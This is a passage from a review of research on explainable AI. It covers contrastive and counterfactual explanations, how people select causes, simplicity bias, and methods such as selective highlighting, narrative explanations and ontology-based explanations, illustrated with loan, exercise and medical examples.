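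All three statements are true of the program, but the applicant would act on each one differently. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers have never agreed on how to measure the distance between possible worlds. They suggest that several varied counterfactuals will often help more than the single closest one, and that the choice of counterfactuals should take account of what the person can change.

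Lipton's work suggests why the problem arises. Answering "What would have been different if the bank had approved her?" requires reasoning backwards, from a changed result to changed causes, and he notes that such questions tend to have no definite answer. If a match had not lit, we can't say whether anyone would still have struck it. He thinks people who ask why Smith rather than Jones fell ill often want to know what made the difference for Smith, with Jones standing in for a healthy Smith. The applicant's neighbour likewise stands in for an approved version of her. His case is one definite example of getting approved, so comparing her with him singles out debt. A counterfactual method without a neighbour has to rely on its distance measure, which the applicant did not choose and may never see.

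*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) approaches contrast through what is absent from an input. Its method finds a pertinent positive, which is a minimal set of features whose presence is sufficient for the classification, and a pertinent negative, which is a minimal set of features that must be absent. For a handwritten 4 with an open top, the pertinent positive would be the few strokes that are enough to make it a 4, and the pertinent negative would be the missing stroke across the top, which would turn it into a 9 if added. Dhurandhar and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits, procurement fraud records and measurements of brain activity, and reported that experts found the results easy to understand and evaluate. Other methods express a contrast by showing training examples from each class.

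### Whose foil?

A pertinent negative explains why the digit is a 4 rather than a 9 even if the person expected a 7. Buçinca and colleagues point out that most technical methods choose as the foil the alternative closest to the model's decision. But that may not be the alternative the person expected. If the insect program's second choice was "bee", its explanation will be that the creature has no stinger, which doesn't help an entomologist who thought it was a beetle.

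To get a foil, the program must either ask the person what they expected or guess. Asking is accurate, but it takes an extra step, and earlier studies found that people dislike receiving advice after committing to an answer.

Besch and Gerstenberg studied how people make this guess. They wrote 15 short stories based on five scenarios and divided 200 participants among four tasks. In one story, Sally opens a window and somebody asks why. One group chose which of three foils the questioner meant, such as Sally doing something else or somebody else opening the window. Of the other three groups, one judged what was likely to happen next before knowing the outcome, one judged which alternative was most similar to what happened, and one judged what could have happened instead.

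Answers to the last question predicted the chosen foils best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for expectations formed in advance. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people work out the foil by considering what would seem surprising once the outcome is known. The result is plausible but less striking than a correlation of 0.82 would normally be, because asking "what could have happened instead?" is very close to asking for a foil directly. The clearer lesson for software is that similarity to the actual outcome, roughly what a nearest-class method uses, was a poorer guide.

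They also gave the stories to four language models, all since superseded. Llama-3.1-70B's most common foil matched the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 stories, GPT-5.2's in 10, and those of two much smaller models in 6 and 5. The models' foils were not reliably linked to their own judgments of what could have happened instead. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may need to state the foil when they ask a chatbot why something happened.

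### Predicting the foil: pilates or resistance training

Earlier studies had found that AI advice with explanations did little to improve people's own skills. Buçinca and colleagues thought this was partly because most systems give what they call unilateral explanations, which justify the AI's choice without comparing it with any alternative. They built a system to explain the AI's choice by contrasting it with the one a person would probably have made. The system predicts this foil from other people's choices.

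Their task was to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62 and retired, gets little exercise, and enjoys indoor and group activities. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system produces its explanation in four stages:

1. **The task model chooses the fact.** It scores each exercise on how well it suits Natalie's fitness, her goals and her preferences, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds up the results. The weights come from the rankings of an expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement. Pilates gets the highest total.
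2. **The human model chooses the foil.** It uses the same kinds of scores, but its weights come from the choices of ordinary people who did the task without help. Leaving aside the AI's own choice, it selects the exercise with the highest total, which is resistance training.
3. **The contrast module compares them.** It takes the expert-weighted scores for pilates and subtracts those for resistance training, one dimension at a time. It drops any dimension where the result is zero.
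4. **A language model writes the text.** GPT-4 receives the two exercises and the dimensions on which they differ, and turns these into sentences, adding small pieces of common knowledge where needed.

The third stage is the Difference Condition in the form of arithmetic. In symbols, the difference vector is

Δ = *w* ∘ *g*(*x*, fact) − *w* ∘ *g*(*x*, foil)

where *x* is Natalie, *g* is the list of scores for an exercise, *w* is the list of expert weights, and ∘ means multiplying the two lists item by item. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pilates has weighted scores of 1 for muscle building and 3 for flexibility, that resistance training has 2 and 0, and that the two are equal on everything else. The differences are −1 for muscle building, +3 for flexibility, and zero elsewhere. The explanation therefore concedes that resistance training may build muscle better and argues that pilates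 does more for flexibility. It does not mention that pilates is gentle, indoor and sociable, as the unilateral explanation does. This also offers a practical answer to Lipton's question about differences that pull in opposite directions, which is to report both and say which side wins.

The human model only selects the foil. The explanation then compares the two exercises using the expert's weights, so it shows how they differ according to the expert, but not why people prefer resistance training. Someone who chose resistance training because she thought older people mainly need strength would get the same text as someone who overlooked the word "flexibility" in Natalie's description.

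To test the system, Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 people online and kept 628 after removing those who seemed inattentive. Each person did five tasks alone, then 14 tasks under one of five conditions, then five more alone. The simulated AI was right about 71% of the time, while people without help were right about 30%. The table shows the average share of correct answers on the last five tasks, adjusted for how well people did on the first five.

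| Condition during the 14 tasks | Adjusted post-test score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.32 |
| AI's choice with a unilateral explanation | 0.39 |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 0.41 |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, shown after they made it | 0.43 |
| Contrast with the predicted foil | 0.47 |

Unlike the studies of visual puzzles and law-school questions, this experiment tested people on new cases without the AI, so it measured learning from the model. People who saw the predicted foil did significantly better afterwards than those who saw unilateral explanations (*p* = 0.02), though only by less than half a question out of five. While the AI was present, accuracy was not detectably lower with the predicted foil (56%) than with unilateral explanations (58%).

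The other comparisons make it harder to say why the predicted foil helped. It beat the random foil only marginally (*p* = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a random exercise was still a reasonable option in this task, whereas a random medical treatment would be absurd. A contrast with the person's own choice did not significantly beat unilateral explanations, and it left people feeling less competent and less in control, even though it should work best if the benefit comes from addressing what that person was thinking. But this condition also differed in that people received the explanation only after answering, and got a unilateral one whenever they had agreed with the AI. Those who saw the predicted foil learned what "many people" would choose, and repeated warnings about a popular mistake may be instructive in themselves.

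The comparison with no AI also needs some caution. The researchers removed people who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, but they describe applying this rule only to the groups that had AI help. This could have made those groups look better than the group without AI. The rule matters less for the comparison between contrastive and unilateral explanations, because it applied to both groups.

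Contrast did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time, whether they saw the predicted foil or a unilateral explanation. The design may be partly responsible, because whenever the AI made a mistake, the foil was an even worse exercise, which made the wrong answer look good. The benefit was also uneven. With the predicted foil, people who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking reached 0.52 on the final tasks, while those who scored low reached 0.42. The final tasks came right after the training, and the participants were online workers, not professionals learning their own trade.

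### Ranges instead of single points

A counterfactual such as "with an income of 45, you would have got the loan" describes a single point on the far side of the decision boundary. The applicant still has to guess what happens at 44 or 50. An interval counterfactual describes a region in which the output changes. For example, the bank could tell her that it would approve any income from 40 to 42 combined with any debt from 15 to 20. Even the worst combination in that region, an income of 40 and a debt of 20, scores exactly 30.

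Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested whether interval counterfactuals help people more than point counterfactuals. They randomly assigned 236 online participants to receive no explanation, SHAP scores, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. Participants estimated the prices of Dutch houses from ten features, such as living area and year of construction. Both kinds of counterfactual described how a house would have to differ for the AI to value it at 50,000 less.

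Participants first estimated 20 prices with the AI's prediction and the explanation in view. Only participants given intervals came significantly closer to the true prices than the control group, which saw no explanations. For points, the improvement fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.079). Röber and colleagues say their results clearly show that intervals are superior, but they also report no significant difference between the types of explanation. The comparisons with the control group do not establish that intervals are better than points.

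The next 20 houses came closer to a test of transfer. Participants saw only the features and had to estimate both the true price and the AI's prediction before seeing the right answers and the explanation. The groups did not differ significantly on either estimate. The intervals may have helped people use a prediction they could see, but there was no sign that people had learned more about the model or about house prices. This fits the finding by van der Waa and colleagues that what-if statements did not help people predict a system's advice.

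In the last part, participants chose whether to rely on the AI or themselves for each of 30 houses. Those who had seen intervals chose the AI significantly more often than the control group, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. The intervals thus increased people's reliance on the AI without measurably improving their ability to predict its output.

### Asking a software agent why it did that

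A contrast can also shorten the explanation of an action. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, the study of agents with programmed beliefs, desires and intentions, gives the example of an agent that wants coffee. It can go to the staff kitchen, which requires a staff card, to the office of a colleague called Ann, or to a shop. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

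- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- Its own card was available.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It prefers its own card to a colleague's.
- It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the question is "why did you get your own card instead of borrowing a colleague's?", only two parts remain, that the agent's own card was available and that it prefers to use it. The other four would also apply if the agent had borrowed a card and gone to the kitchen. When the questioner does not name a foil, the method finds every action the agent could have taken instead and keeps any factor relevant to at least one of them. This avoids guessing the wrong foil but makes the answer longer.

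Contrastive explanations can be much shorter than full ones. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* reports a test on 1,000 randomly generated decision structures. When full explanations grew beyond about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation did not get longer.

People did not consistently prefer the shorter, contrastive explanations to the full ones. The experiment used a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each, and the analysis covered 104 participants. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones, and a third saw none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions for all six scenarios. They preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two, and had no significant preference in the other two.

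People who had seen contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those who had seen full ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale. They thought they understood the system better in only one of six scenarios. Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who had seen full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had seen no explanation. The experiment did not test whether anyone could predict what the robot or the drone would do next, so it is evidence about trust and perceived understanding but not about knowledge transfer.

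One of the scenarios in which people preferred the full explanation shows what can happen when the system picks the wrong foil. The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with tossing it in the air. The pancake had to be ready either way, so the method left that fact out. But anyone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment, rather than a minute later, needed to know that it was ready.

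## Selection: which few causes people accept as the explanation

A contrast removes the causes that the fact and the foil share, but many may remain. The psychologist Denis Hilton diagrammed the causes in a story about a fatal car accident. The story is only a few paragraphs long, but Miller reports that the diagram has more than 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the accident. Hilton argues that people select causes because they cannot take in chains of this size.

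The cause people pick depends on what was unusual and on whose point of view they take. In an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants read about Mr Jones, who drives through a yellow light on his way home and is hit by a truck driven by a teenager who has taken drugs. In one version, Mr Jones has chosen an unusual route to enjoy the view along the beach. In the other, he has taken his normal route but left a little early. Participants imagined that they belonged to his family and completed a sentence beginning "if only". Those who had read about the unusual route were more likely to wish he had taken his normal one, and those who had read about the early departure were more likely to wish he had left at his usual time. In a second study, participants took the point of view of the teenager's family, and more often changed something the teenager had done.

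### Abnormal conditions

Hilton and Ben Slugoski turned this preference for the unusual into a theory, the abnormal conditions model. It holds that people explain an event by citing a necessary condition that departs from what they and their listeners both consider normal. The explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 required both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere. Every shuttle launches through oxygen, but few have faulty seals, so people accept the seals as the explanation. Hilton notes that people would prefer the seals even if these were only the probable cause. The presence of oxygen is certain, but listeners already know about it.

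The same events can have different explanations depending on what is normal. *Human-friendly Explanations* gives the example of a student who has not studied, cannot answer the teacher's questions, and fails the course. If the teacher questions 95 students in 100, the student failed because he did not study. If the teacher questions only two in 100, the better explanation is that the teacher happened to question him.

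Feature attribution ignores how unusual a feature's value is. "Income −10, debt −5" ranks the rejected applicant's features by how much they lowered her score. Suppose a third of applicants earn as little as she does, but only one in fifty owes as much. A person explaining the rejection might well cite the debt, although income lowered her score twice as much. *Human-friendly Explanations* advises including an abnormal feature even if normal features had just as much influence, but it doesn't cover cases where the abnormal feature had less.

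People also favour causes that somebody controlled. Hilton and colleagues told participants about an accident on an icy road, where the ice came from a person who deliberately sprayed the road, a person who unintentionally put water there, or a storm. Participants rated the deliberate act as the best explanation and the storm as the worst.

### Necessity, robustness and responsibility

Another criterion is whether the cause was necessary for the outcome. Miller describes a beetle species whose wings grow unusually long at certain temperatures if the beetle has either of two mutations. Temperature explains the long wings better than the mutation a particular beetle has, because the other mutation would have had the same effect, whereas nothing could have replaced the temperature. A third mutation that lengthened the wings at any temperature would be an even better explanation, because it would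 be sufficient on its own.

That third mutation is also a robust cause, meaning one that would still produce the outcome if other conditions were somewhat different. Robust causes help a listener predict more. The bank's program rejects anyone who earns 25, whatever they owe, so an applicant with that income who is told "your income was too low" can correctly infer that paying off her debts won't help. Our applicant earns 40, and the program rejects people with that income only if they owe more than 20. If she is told the same thing, she may wrongly conclude that paying off her debts won't help.

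Necessity is a poor test when an outcome has more support than it needs. Suppose Mr B beats Mr G in an election by 11 votes to 0. No single vote was necessary, since he would also have won 10–1, but it would be odd to say that nobody's vote caused his victory. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with such cases by giving each cause a degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1/(*N* + 1)

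Here *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause. Anything that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0.

Take any one of the eleven voters. If five of the others had voted for Mr G, the result would have been 6–5, and her vote would have decided the election. Four would not be enough, because the result would then be 7–4, and Mr B would still win if she switched. So *N* is 5, and her responsibility is 1/6. If the real result had been 6–5, *N* would be 0 and each of Mr B's voters would have a responsibility of 1. After a 1001–0 victory, each would have 1/501. (Miller's informal summary of the definition counts the changes needed to prevent the outcome. That would be six votes in the 11–0 election, giving 1/7, so calculations should follow the original.)

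*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) stresses that these degrees do not behave like probabilities. The eleven voters' degrees add up to 11/6 rather than 1. Still, the measure fits people's judgments fairly well. Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado had teams play a game in which each player counted the triangles in an image, and the team won or lost on its combined accuracy. Afterwards, players rated each person's responsibility for the result. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted the ratings better than either the size of the player's error or a simple test of whether the result would have changed without it. Miller infers that people will accept a more responsible cause as a better explanation. This is plausible, but the study did not ask players to rate explanations.

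Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility can identify causes that a simpler method misses. Suppose another bank's program rejects anyone who has an unpaid bill or a past bankruptcy, and an applicant has both. A method that changes one feature at a time would identify neither as a cause, because removing either one alone doesn't change the decision. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, each has a responsibility of 1/2, because each would be decisive if the other were absent. If the bank mentions only the unpaid bill, the applicant may pay it, apply again, and be rejected again.

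### Simple explanations and probable ones

In the Challenger example, people choose among causes that all contributed. But people often don't know which causes were present and have to choose between rival explanations. The philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence sets out seven principles for how they make that choice. People accept an explanation more readily if it fits what they already believe. Other things being equal, they also prefer explanations that cite fewer causes and explain more events.

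Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall tested the last two ideas with stories such as one about Cheryl, who has gained weight, feels tired and is nauseous. Each symptom could have a separate cause, with Cheryl having stopped exercising, contracted mononucleosis and caught a stomach virus, or she could be pregnant, which would explain all three. Participants preferred the pregnancy explanation.

But they may have thought it more likely. Lombrozo (2007) points out in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* that if the four conditions are about equally common, having three of them at once cannot be more probable than being pregnant. Read and Marcus-Newhall also asked participants how probable each cause was. In every story, the product of the probabilities for the complex explanation was lower than the probability of the simple one.

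To separate simplicity from probability, Lombrozo invented diseases on a planet called Zorg. An alien named Treda has sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease causes both symptoms, a second causes only the soreness, and a third causes only the spots. When participants had no information about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the disease that causes both symptoms as the most satisfying explanation.

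Next, 144 students also learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most extreme version, 50 had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 610 and 620 had the other two diseases, respectively. If the diseases are independent, the probability that an alien has both common diseases is 610/750 × 620/750, or about 67%, compared with only 7% for the single disease. Still, 39% of participants chose the single disease.

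Lombrozo found that participants as a group took account of the probabilities but behaved as if the simple explanation had started out about four times as likely as the complex one. If *r* is the true probability of the simple explanation divided by that of the complex one, then a share of 4*r*/(4*r* + 1) should choose the simple one. The table compares this prediction with the results for five of the eight versions, each with 18 participants.

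| Simple : complex | Expected with no bias | Expected with a fourfold head start | Chose the simple explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 : 1 | 94% | 98% | 94% |
| 9 : 10 | 47% | 78% | 89% |
| 2 : 3 | 40% | 73% | 61% |
| 1 : 2 | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 : 10 | 9% | 29% | 39% |

Inability to do the arithmetic does not explain the result, because 69% of participants correctly solved a separate problem that needed the same calculation.

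Another experiment is more worrying if explanations are meant to pass on knowledge. Instead of reading numbers, 108 participants watched screens of aliens being tested for each disease. They explained Treda's symptoms, then estimated how common the diseases were. About 7% of the aliens had the single disease cited by the simple explanation. When the complex explanation was twice as likely, people who had chosen it estimated 8% on average, while those who had chosen the simple one estimated 19%. When the complex explanation was ten times as likely, the averages were 10% and 29%. Lombrozo concludes that accepting the simple explanation distorted people's estimates, because the error appeared only when that explanation was improbable and only for the disease it cited.

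The bias shrank when participants no longer had to combine probabilities themselves. In the 2:3 version, 61% had chosen the single disease. When Lombrozo told participants that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases and 50 had the single one, that share fell to 17%. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one reduced it only to 46%, which was not a significant change.

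Later work found that the preference for simple explanations depends on the causal structure. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, participants strongly preferred one cause over two when there were two independent effects, as in Treda's case. The preference was modest when the alternative was two causes that jointly produced a single effect, and it reversed in a third arrangement. It also matters which causes are counted. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* distinguishes the total number of causes in an explanation from the number of root causes, which the explanation leaves unexplained. If one disease causes another, the explanation has two causes but only one root cause. The preference may also be partly reasonable. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) suggest that people may expect a single disease because they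 assume that diseases are rare.

People sometimes prefer the longer of two explanations. When John Leddo and colleagues asked why Fred went to a restaurant, participants rated "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" as more likely than "Fred was hungry", although two facts can't be more probable together than either is alone.

An explanation program with full access to a model doesn't have to guess which features the model used, but its listener does. Lombrozo's results suggest that the listener may settle on one cause when two causes produced the outcome. Telling the applicant explicitly that her income and debt together led to the rejection might prevent this, much as giving the figure of 73 did in the Zorg experiment.

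### Causes and statistics

Miller argues that statistics alone do not satisfy people as explanations, and illustrates this with an example from John and Susan Josephson. Somebody takes a red ball from a bag that contains only red balls. The fact that all the balls are red explains why the person drew a red ball and not one of another colour, but it does not explain why that ball is red. "Someone painted it" would explain that. In Miller's own example, a student who asks why she got 50% on an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. A reason why most students scored so low would be better, and a reason for her own mark would be better still.

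A statistic may not tell people what caused a decision. Suppose the applicant asks why the bank's program rejected her and hears that it rejects 95% of people who owe as much as she does. This could be true even if the program didn't use debt, because people with large debts might also have low incomes. She can't tell whether owing less would help. If she hears instead that her debt took 15 points off her score and she missed the cut-off by 5, she knows a cause and can work out what would happen if she owed less.

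The program's rule came from statistics about past customers, which complicates the explanation. Suppose the bank adds a feature for applications on paper, because past customers who applied on paper defaulted more often, and the program now takes 6 points off for it. An applicant who would have scored 34 gets 28 and is rejected. The paper form caused the rejection, which anyone can confirm by entering the same details as an online application, but it didn't make her any less likely to repay. "Because you applied on paper" is therefore a causal explanation of the program's output but only a statistic about borrowers. As a statement about borrowers, it is like the answer "most students got 50%", and the bank may have no idea why paper applicants default more.

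The case fits Martens and colleagues' distinction between why a system denied credit and why a person is not creditworthy, and anyone who uses the word "cause" in an explanation has to specify which they mean. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) draws a related distinction between a model's boundary and the task's boundary. Citing theoretical work by Chen and colleagues, the paper notes that feature attributions can reveal only how the model decides. People can spot the model's errors only by comparing how it decides with their own ideas about which features should matter.

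### Selection by machine

The simplest way to apply these findings is to shorten the list of causes. *Human-friendly Explanations* recommends giving one to three reasons, "even if the world is more complex", and says that LIME does this well. Another way is to train a sparse model, which uses only a few features. The two explanations may look identical, but the shortened list leaves out features that the model used, while the sparse model's list can include them all.

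Lai and colleagues let people decide what to keep. Their task was to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from a model that highlighted the words behind its prediction. The method has two steps:

1. **Input.** On a small sample of reviews, people indicate which words they consider relevant to the judgment.
2. **Selection.** A second model learns from these answers to predict which words people will find relevant in new reviews, and the system greys out the rest.

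The first study had 118 participants. Some gave their own input, either by criticising the model's highlights or by choosing words freely, while a control group saw the original highlights. Selection did not significantly affect accuracy or how often people followed the model's mistakes. In the second study, which had 161 participants, the input came from people in the first. Among participants who saw randomly chosen reviews, selection raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8% and lowered the share of the model's mistakes that people followed from 44.4% to 31.5%. Selection again brought no significant improvement for participants who saw the 20 fixed reviews from the first study. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the fixed set, because errors in the first study had clustered on two of its reviews.

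Selection helped on the random reviews because it greyed out words that people thought irrelevant, which were often the words that had misled the model. When the model was wrong, 35.9% of the highlighted words supported the right answer before selection, and 43.5% did afterwards. The remaining highlights reflected the review better but showed less of what had driven the model's prediction. Lai and colleagues suggest that the grey words may themselves be a sign of an error. A reader who skips them will think the model more sensible than it is.

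In both studies, people who saw selected explanations felt they understood the model better, but nobody tested whether they could predict its output. The model was also wrong on half of the test reviews, so there were unusually many mistakes for selection to correct. People's judgments of relevance were sometimes wrong too. "Not" and "no" were among the ten words the system greyed out most often, although "not" can reverse the meaning of a review.

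### Explanations in the form of a story

Other researchers keep four or five features but connect them in a story. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) contrasts a description, which lists features and their scores, with a narrative, which relates the features to one another and to the result. The example is a 22-year-old woman who rents her home and wants to borrow 3,632 euros. The narrative begins with the size of the loan, which counts against her, then cites her age as "the strongest counterweight", and ends with the verdict that she is a good credit risk.

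They ask for four properties in a narrative: a continuous structure, explicit causes and effects, fluent language and a varied vocabulary. They turn these into instructions for a language model and into seven automatic measures. One measure tests whether the order of the sentences matters. It uses perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict:

continuous structure rate = (perplexity when shuffled − perplexity in order) / perplexity in order

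Shuffling the sentences of the loan narrative raises its perplexity by 52%, from 15.10 to 22.89. Shuffling the plain description raises its perplexity by 40%, from 4.65 to 6.49. Across six datasets, text that language models had written freely generally scored better on the seven measures than filled-in templates did.

No people took part in this comparison, so it gives no evidence that narratives teach anyone more. Cedro and Martens also showed that an empty passage can do well on standard measures of text quality. They wrote one with sentences such as "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction". Their own measure of cause and effect gives higher scores to text that often uses phrases such as "therefore" and "as a result", and the empty passage is full of these.

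The generated stories can also invent causes. Several systems received the same attributions for one loan applicant, whom the model had judged a good risk. Renting had counted slightly in her favour, but one system wrote that it raised her risk and that the overall prediction leaned towards higher risk. A system that ranked near the top for narrative quality suggested that a large loan request "may signal confidence in repayment ability", a claim about borrowers that nothing in the attributions supports. Attribution scores don't show how the model's behaviour relates to the world, and a language model asked for a coherent story tends to fill that gap.

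### Does brevity help people learn?

The best-known early test of brevity gave mixed results. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a simple weighted formula. Each participant's formula used either two features or eight, and was either visible or hidden. Every version predicted the same prices for the apartments shown, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

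People who saw the short formula were best at predicting its output. But the formula stayed on the screen while they made their predictions, so the task tested their ability to apply a rule rather than remember one. They were no more inclined than the others to follow the model when doing so would have helped them.

Showing people the formula also made them less likely to correct its mistakes on unusual apartments in the test. These apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. The effect essentially disappeared when a note on the screen pointed out that the apartments were unusual, so the details of the formula had probably distracted people from the apartment itself. In a later, unplanned analysis, the visible eight-feature formula did worst on several measures, including how well people could predict its output.

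Shortening an explanation can also do harm. Miller describes an experiment by Todd Kulesza and colleagues on a program that recommends songs. Its explanations varied in soundness (whether they were correct) and completeness (whether they included all the underlying causes). People built the most accurate picture of the program from explanations that were both sound and complete, although these took more effort. Completeness helped more than soundness. People liked sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification when they got them. An explanation that gives one to three correct reasons for a complicated prediction is usually sound but incomplete.

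A much newer experiment suggests that the number of features is the wrong thing to count. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned*, showed 1,250 people political posts from social media, ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Participants received no explanation of the ranking. They studied the feed, practised predicting which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, and then made further predictions without feedback. Popowski and colleagues expected people to succeed only if an algorithm met three conditions:

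- **Available:** the idea behind it comes readily to mind.
- **Compact:** people can think of it as a single idea.
- **Aligned:** people apply the idea in the same way as the algorithm does.

People's predictions were right 85% of the time for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time for the rest. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The groups did not overlap, as the least predictable algorithm in the first group reached 79.6% and the most predictable in the second reached 61.6%.

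The complexity of the computation made little difference to whether people could predict a ranking. They could predict a ranking by toxicity, although it came from a machine-learning model that nobody could follow by hand. They could not predict a ranking by the proportion of commas, which is easy to compute but hardly anyone thinks of. They also failed with a ranking by likes minus twenty times reposts, divided by views. This formula uses only three quantities, so it would satisfy the advice to give one to three reasons, but the quantities do not form one idea. By contrast, a person can think of likes, views and replies together as "engagement".

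Compactness had no detectable benefit without the other two conditions, yet people were drawn to simple answers whether or not they were correct, as in the Zorg example. About half of those with wrong theories had settled on a single feature. Among people whose feeds ignored likes, views and similar counts, 44% believed that these counts affected the ranking. People with completely wrong theories were right only 55% of the time.

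The theory is partly true by definition, because people who recognise an idea and apply it as the algorithm does are bound to predict the algorithm well. The more informative result is how badly they did when one condition failed. The researchers also decided for themselves which algorithms met which conditions, and the test pairs contrasted posts from the extremes of the ranking. Most importantly for explanation, the experiment shows which behaviour people can learn from examples. One sentence about the commas would probably have been enough to teach that ranking, but this remains untested.

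### Biased selection and hidden reasons

A program that selects causes as people do will also copy their biases. Kahneman and Tversky's participants imagined changing different events depending on whose family they pictured themselves in. A bank also has a point of view, and may prefer to cite an applicant's debt, which she controls, over its own decision to keep using records from before the town's main employer closed. The psychologists Andrei Cimpian and Erika Salomon describe a bias that would make this easier. People tend to explain things by their inherent features and neglect their history. For example, people who are afraid of spiders are more likely to explain their fear by the spiders' legs than by their parents' fear of spiders. An explanation with this bias would describe what the applicant is like and leave out how the bank built its model.

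Selecting the largest contributions avoids some of these biases but can omit the reason that matters most. In Cedro and Martens's credit example, the loan amount and the applicant's age and housing had the three largest scores, and her sex had the fifth largest. An explanation with three reasons would leave out her sex, although someone checking for discrimination most needs to know that it affected the prediction. The effect was small and in her favour, but a man with the same finances might want to know about it.

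A complete list is still not a good default, because details can also hide things, as the visible eight-feature formula shows. Selecting abnormal causes also has a better justification than imitating people, because a listener usually knows the normal conditions already and learns nothing from hearing them again. A designer can keep that advantage without deleting the rest by highlighting the selected parts within the original explanation, as Lai and colleagues suggest. A bank could state its main reasons and then list every other feature its program used, so that an applicant who never suspected that the program used her sex could find it there.

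## A method built from these findings: training examples turned into familiar concepts

Even a well-chosen reason fails if the listener cannot connect it to anything she knows. *Semantic Explanations of Predictions* (Lécué and Wu, 2018) starts from the claim that the main objective of explanations is "to transmit knowledge to humans". Its method collects past cases relevant to a prediction and describes them with concepts people already have.

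They take three findings from Miller's survey and turn each into a requirement:

- **Explanations are social.** The method must therefore attach meaning to the data, in words the listener understands.
- **Explanations are contrastive.** It must therefore give evidence from the class the model chose and from the class it did not choose.
- **People select explanations.** The output must therefore be short and ranked, so that users can pick what seems relevant to them.

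The first translation is the loosest. Miller considers explanation social because the explainer adapts it to what the listener believes, but here every listener gets the same concepts and nobody can ask a follow-up question. The third requirement leaves part of the selection to the user, and Lécué and Wu postpone user profiles to future work. Other researchers choose training examples by their expected effect on a listener's beliefs. When there are more than two classes, Lécué and Wu advise contrasting the prediction only with the one or two classes the model considers next most likely, which may not include the class the listener expected.

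The concepts come from an ontology, a machine-readable hierarchy of concepts and the relations between them. In an ontology of university life, "master's student" and "PhD student" would both sit below "graduate student".

Let *M* be a classifier with two classes and *y* its prediction for the case in question. One function selects training points, and a second function, *F*, turns a set of points into a set of concepts. Lécué and Wu define an informative explanation as

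*e* = *C*⁺ ∪ *C*⁻

where *C*⁺ is *F* applied to the selected points that *M* also assigns to *y*, and *C*⁻ is *F* applied to the selected points that *M* assigns to the other class.

This definition of "informative" does not require the concepts to be true of the case, to have influenced the model, or to be new to the listener. An explanation could meet it without teaching the listener anything, so its value depends on how the method selects and names the points.

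### Choosing the training examples

For each of the two classes, the method looks for points near the decision boundary, which are meant to show the extremes of that class, and for points near the case itself, which show its local context.

Lécué and Wu work this out for two kinds of model. The first is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Its boundary is simple, like the bank's line where income minus half the debt equals 30. For our rejected applicant, the method would collect rejected customers who scored just under 30 and rejected customers whose finances resemble hers. It would then collect approved customers in the same two ways.

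The second model is *k*-nearest neighbours, which classifies a case by looking at the *k* most similar training cases. It has no formula for its decision boundary, so Lécué and Wu use the convex hull of the data instead, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the dots on a chart. This substitute is questionable because a decision boundary is where the prediction changes, which is often in the middle of the data, while a convex hull runs around the outside. On the bank's chart, the hull would pass through the richest, poorest and most indebted customers, many of whom are far from the cut-off. In their worked example, Lécué and Wu also compute the hull from all the training points together, so it would be the same whatever the classifier predicted.

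A hull can contain many points, especially when the data has many features. The method therefore takes the feature that varies most, marks equally spaced values along it, and samples hull points near each value. It gives each sampled point a weight of 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the point's distance from the case, so a point at distance 1 has a weight of 1/2 and a point at distance 9 has a weight of 1/10.

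The worked example uses records of 306 patients who had breast cancer surgery at a Chicago hospital in a study that ran from 1958 to 1970. The task is to predict whether a patient survived for at least five years. The three features are the patient's age, the year of the operation, and the number of axillary (armpit) lymph nodes in which doctors found cancer.

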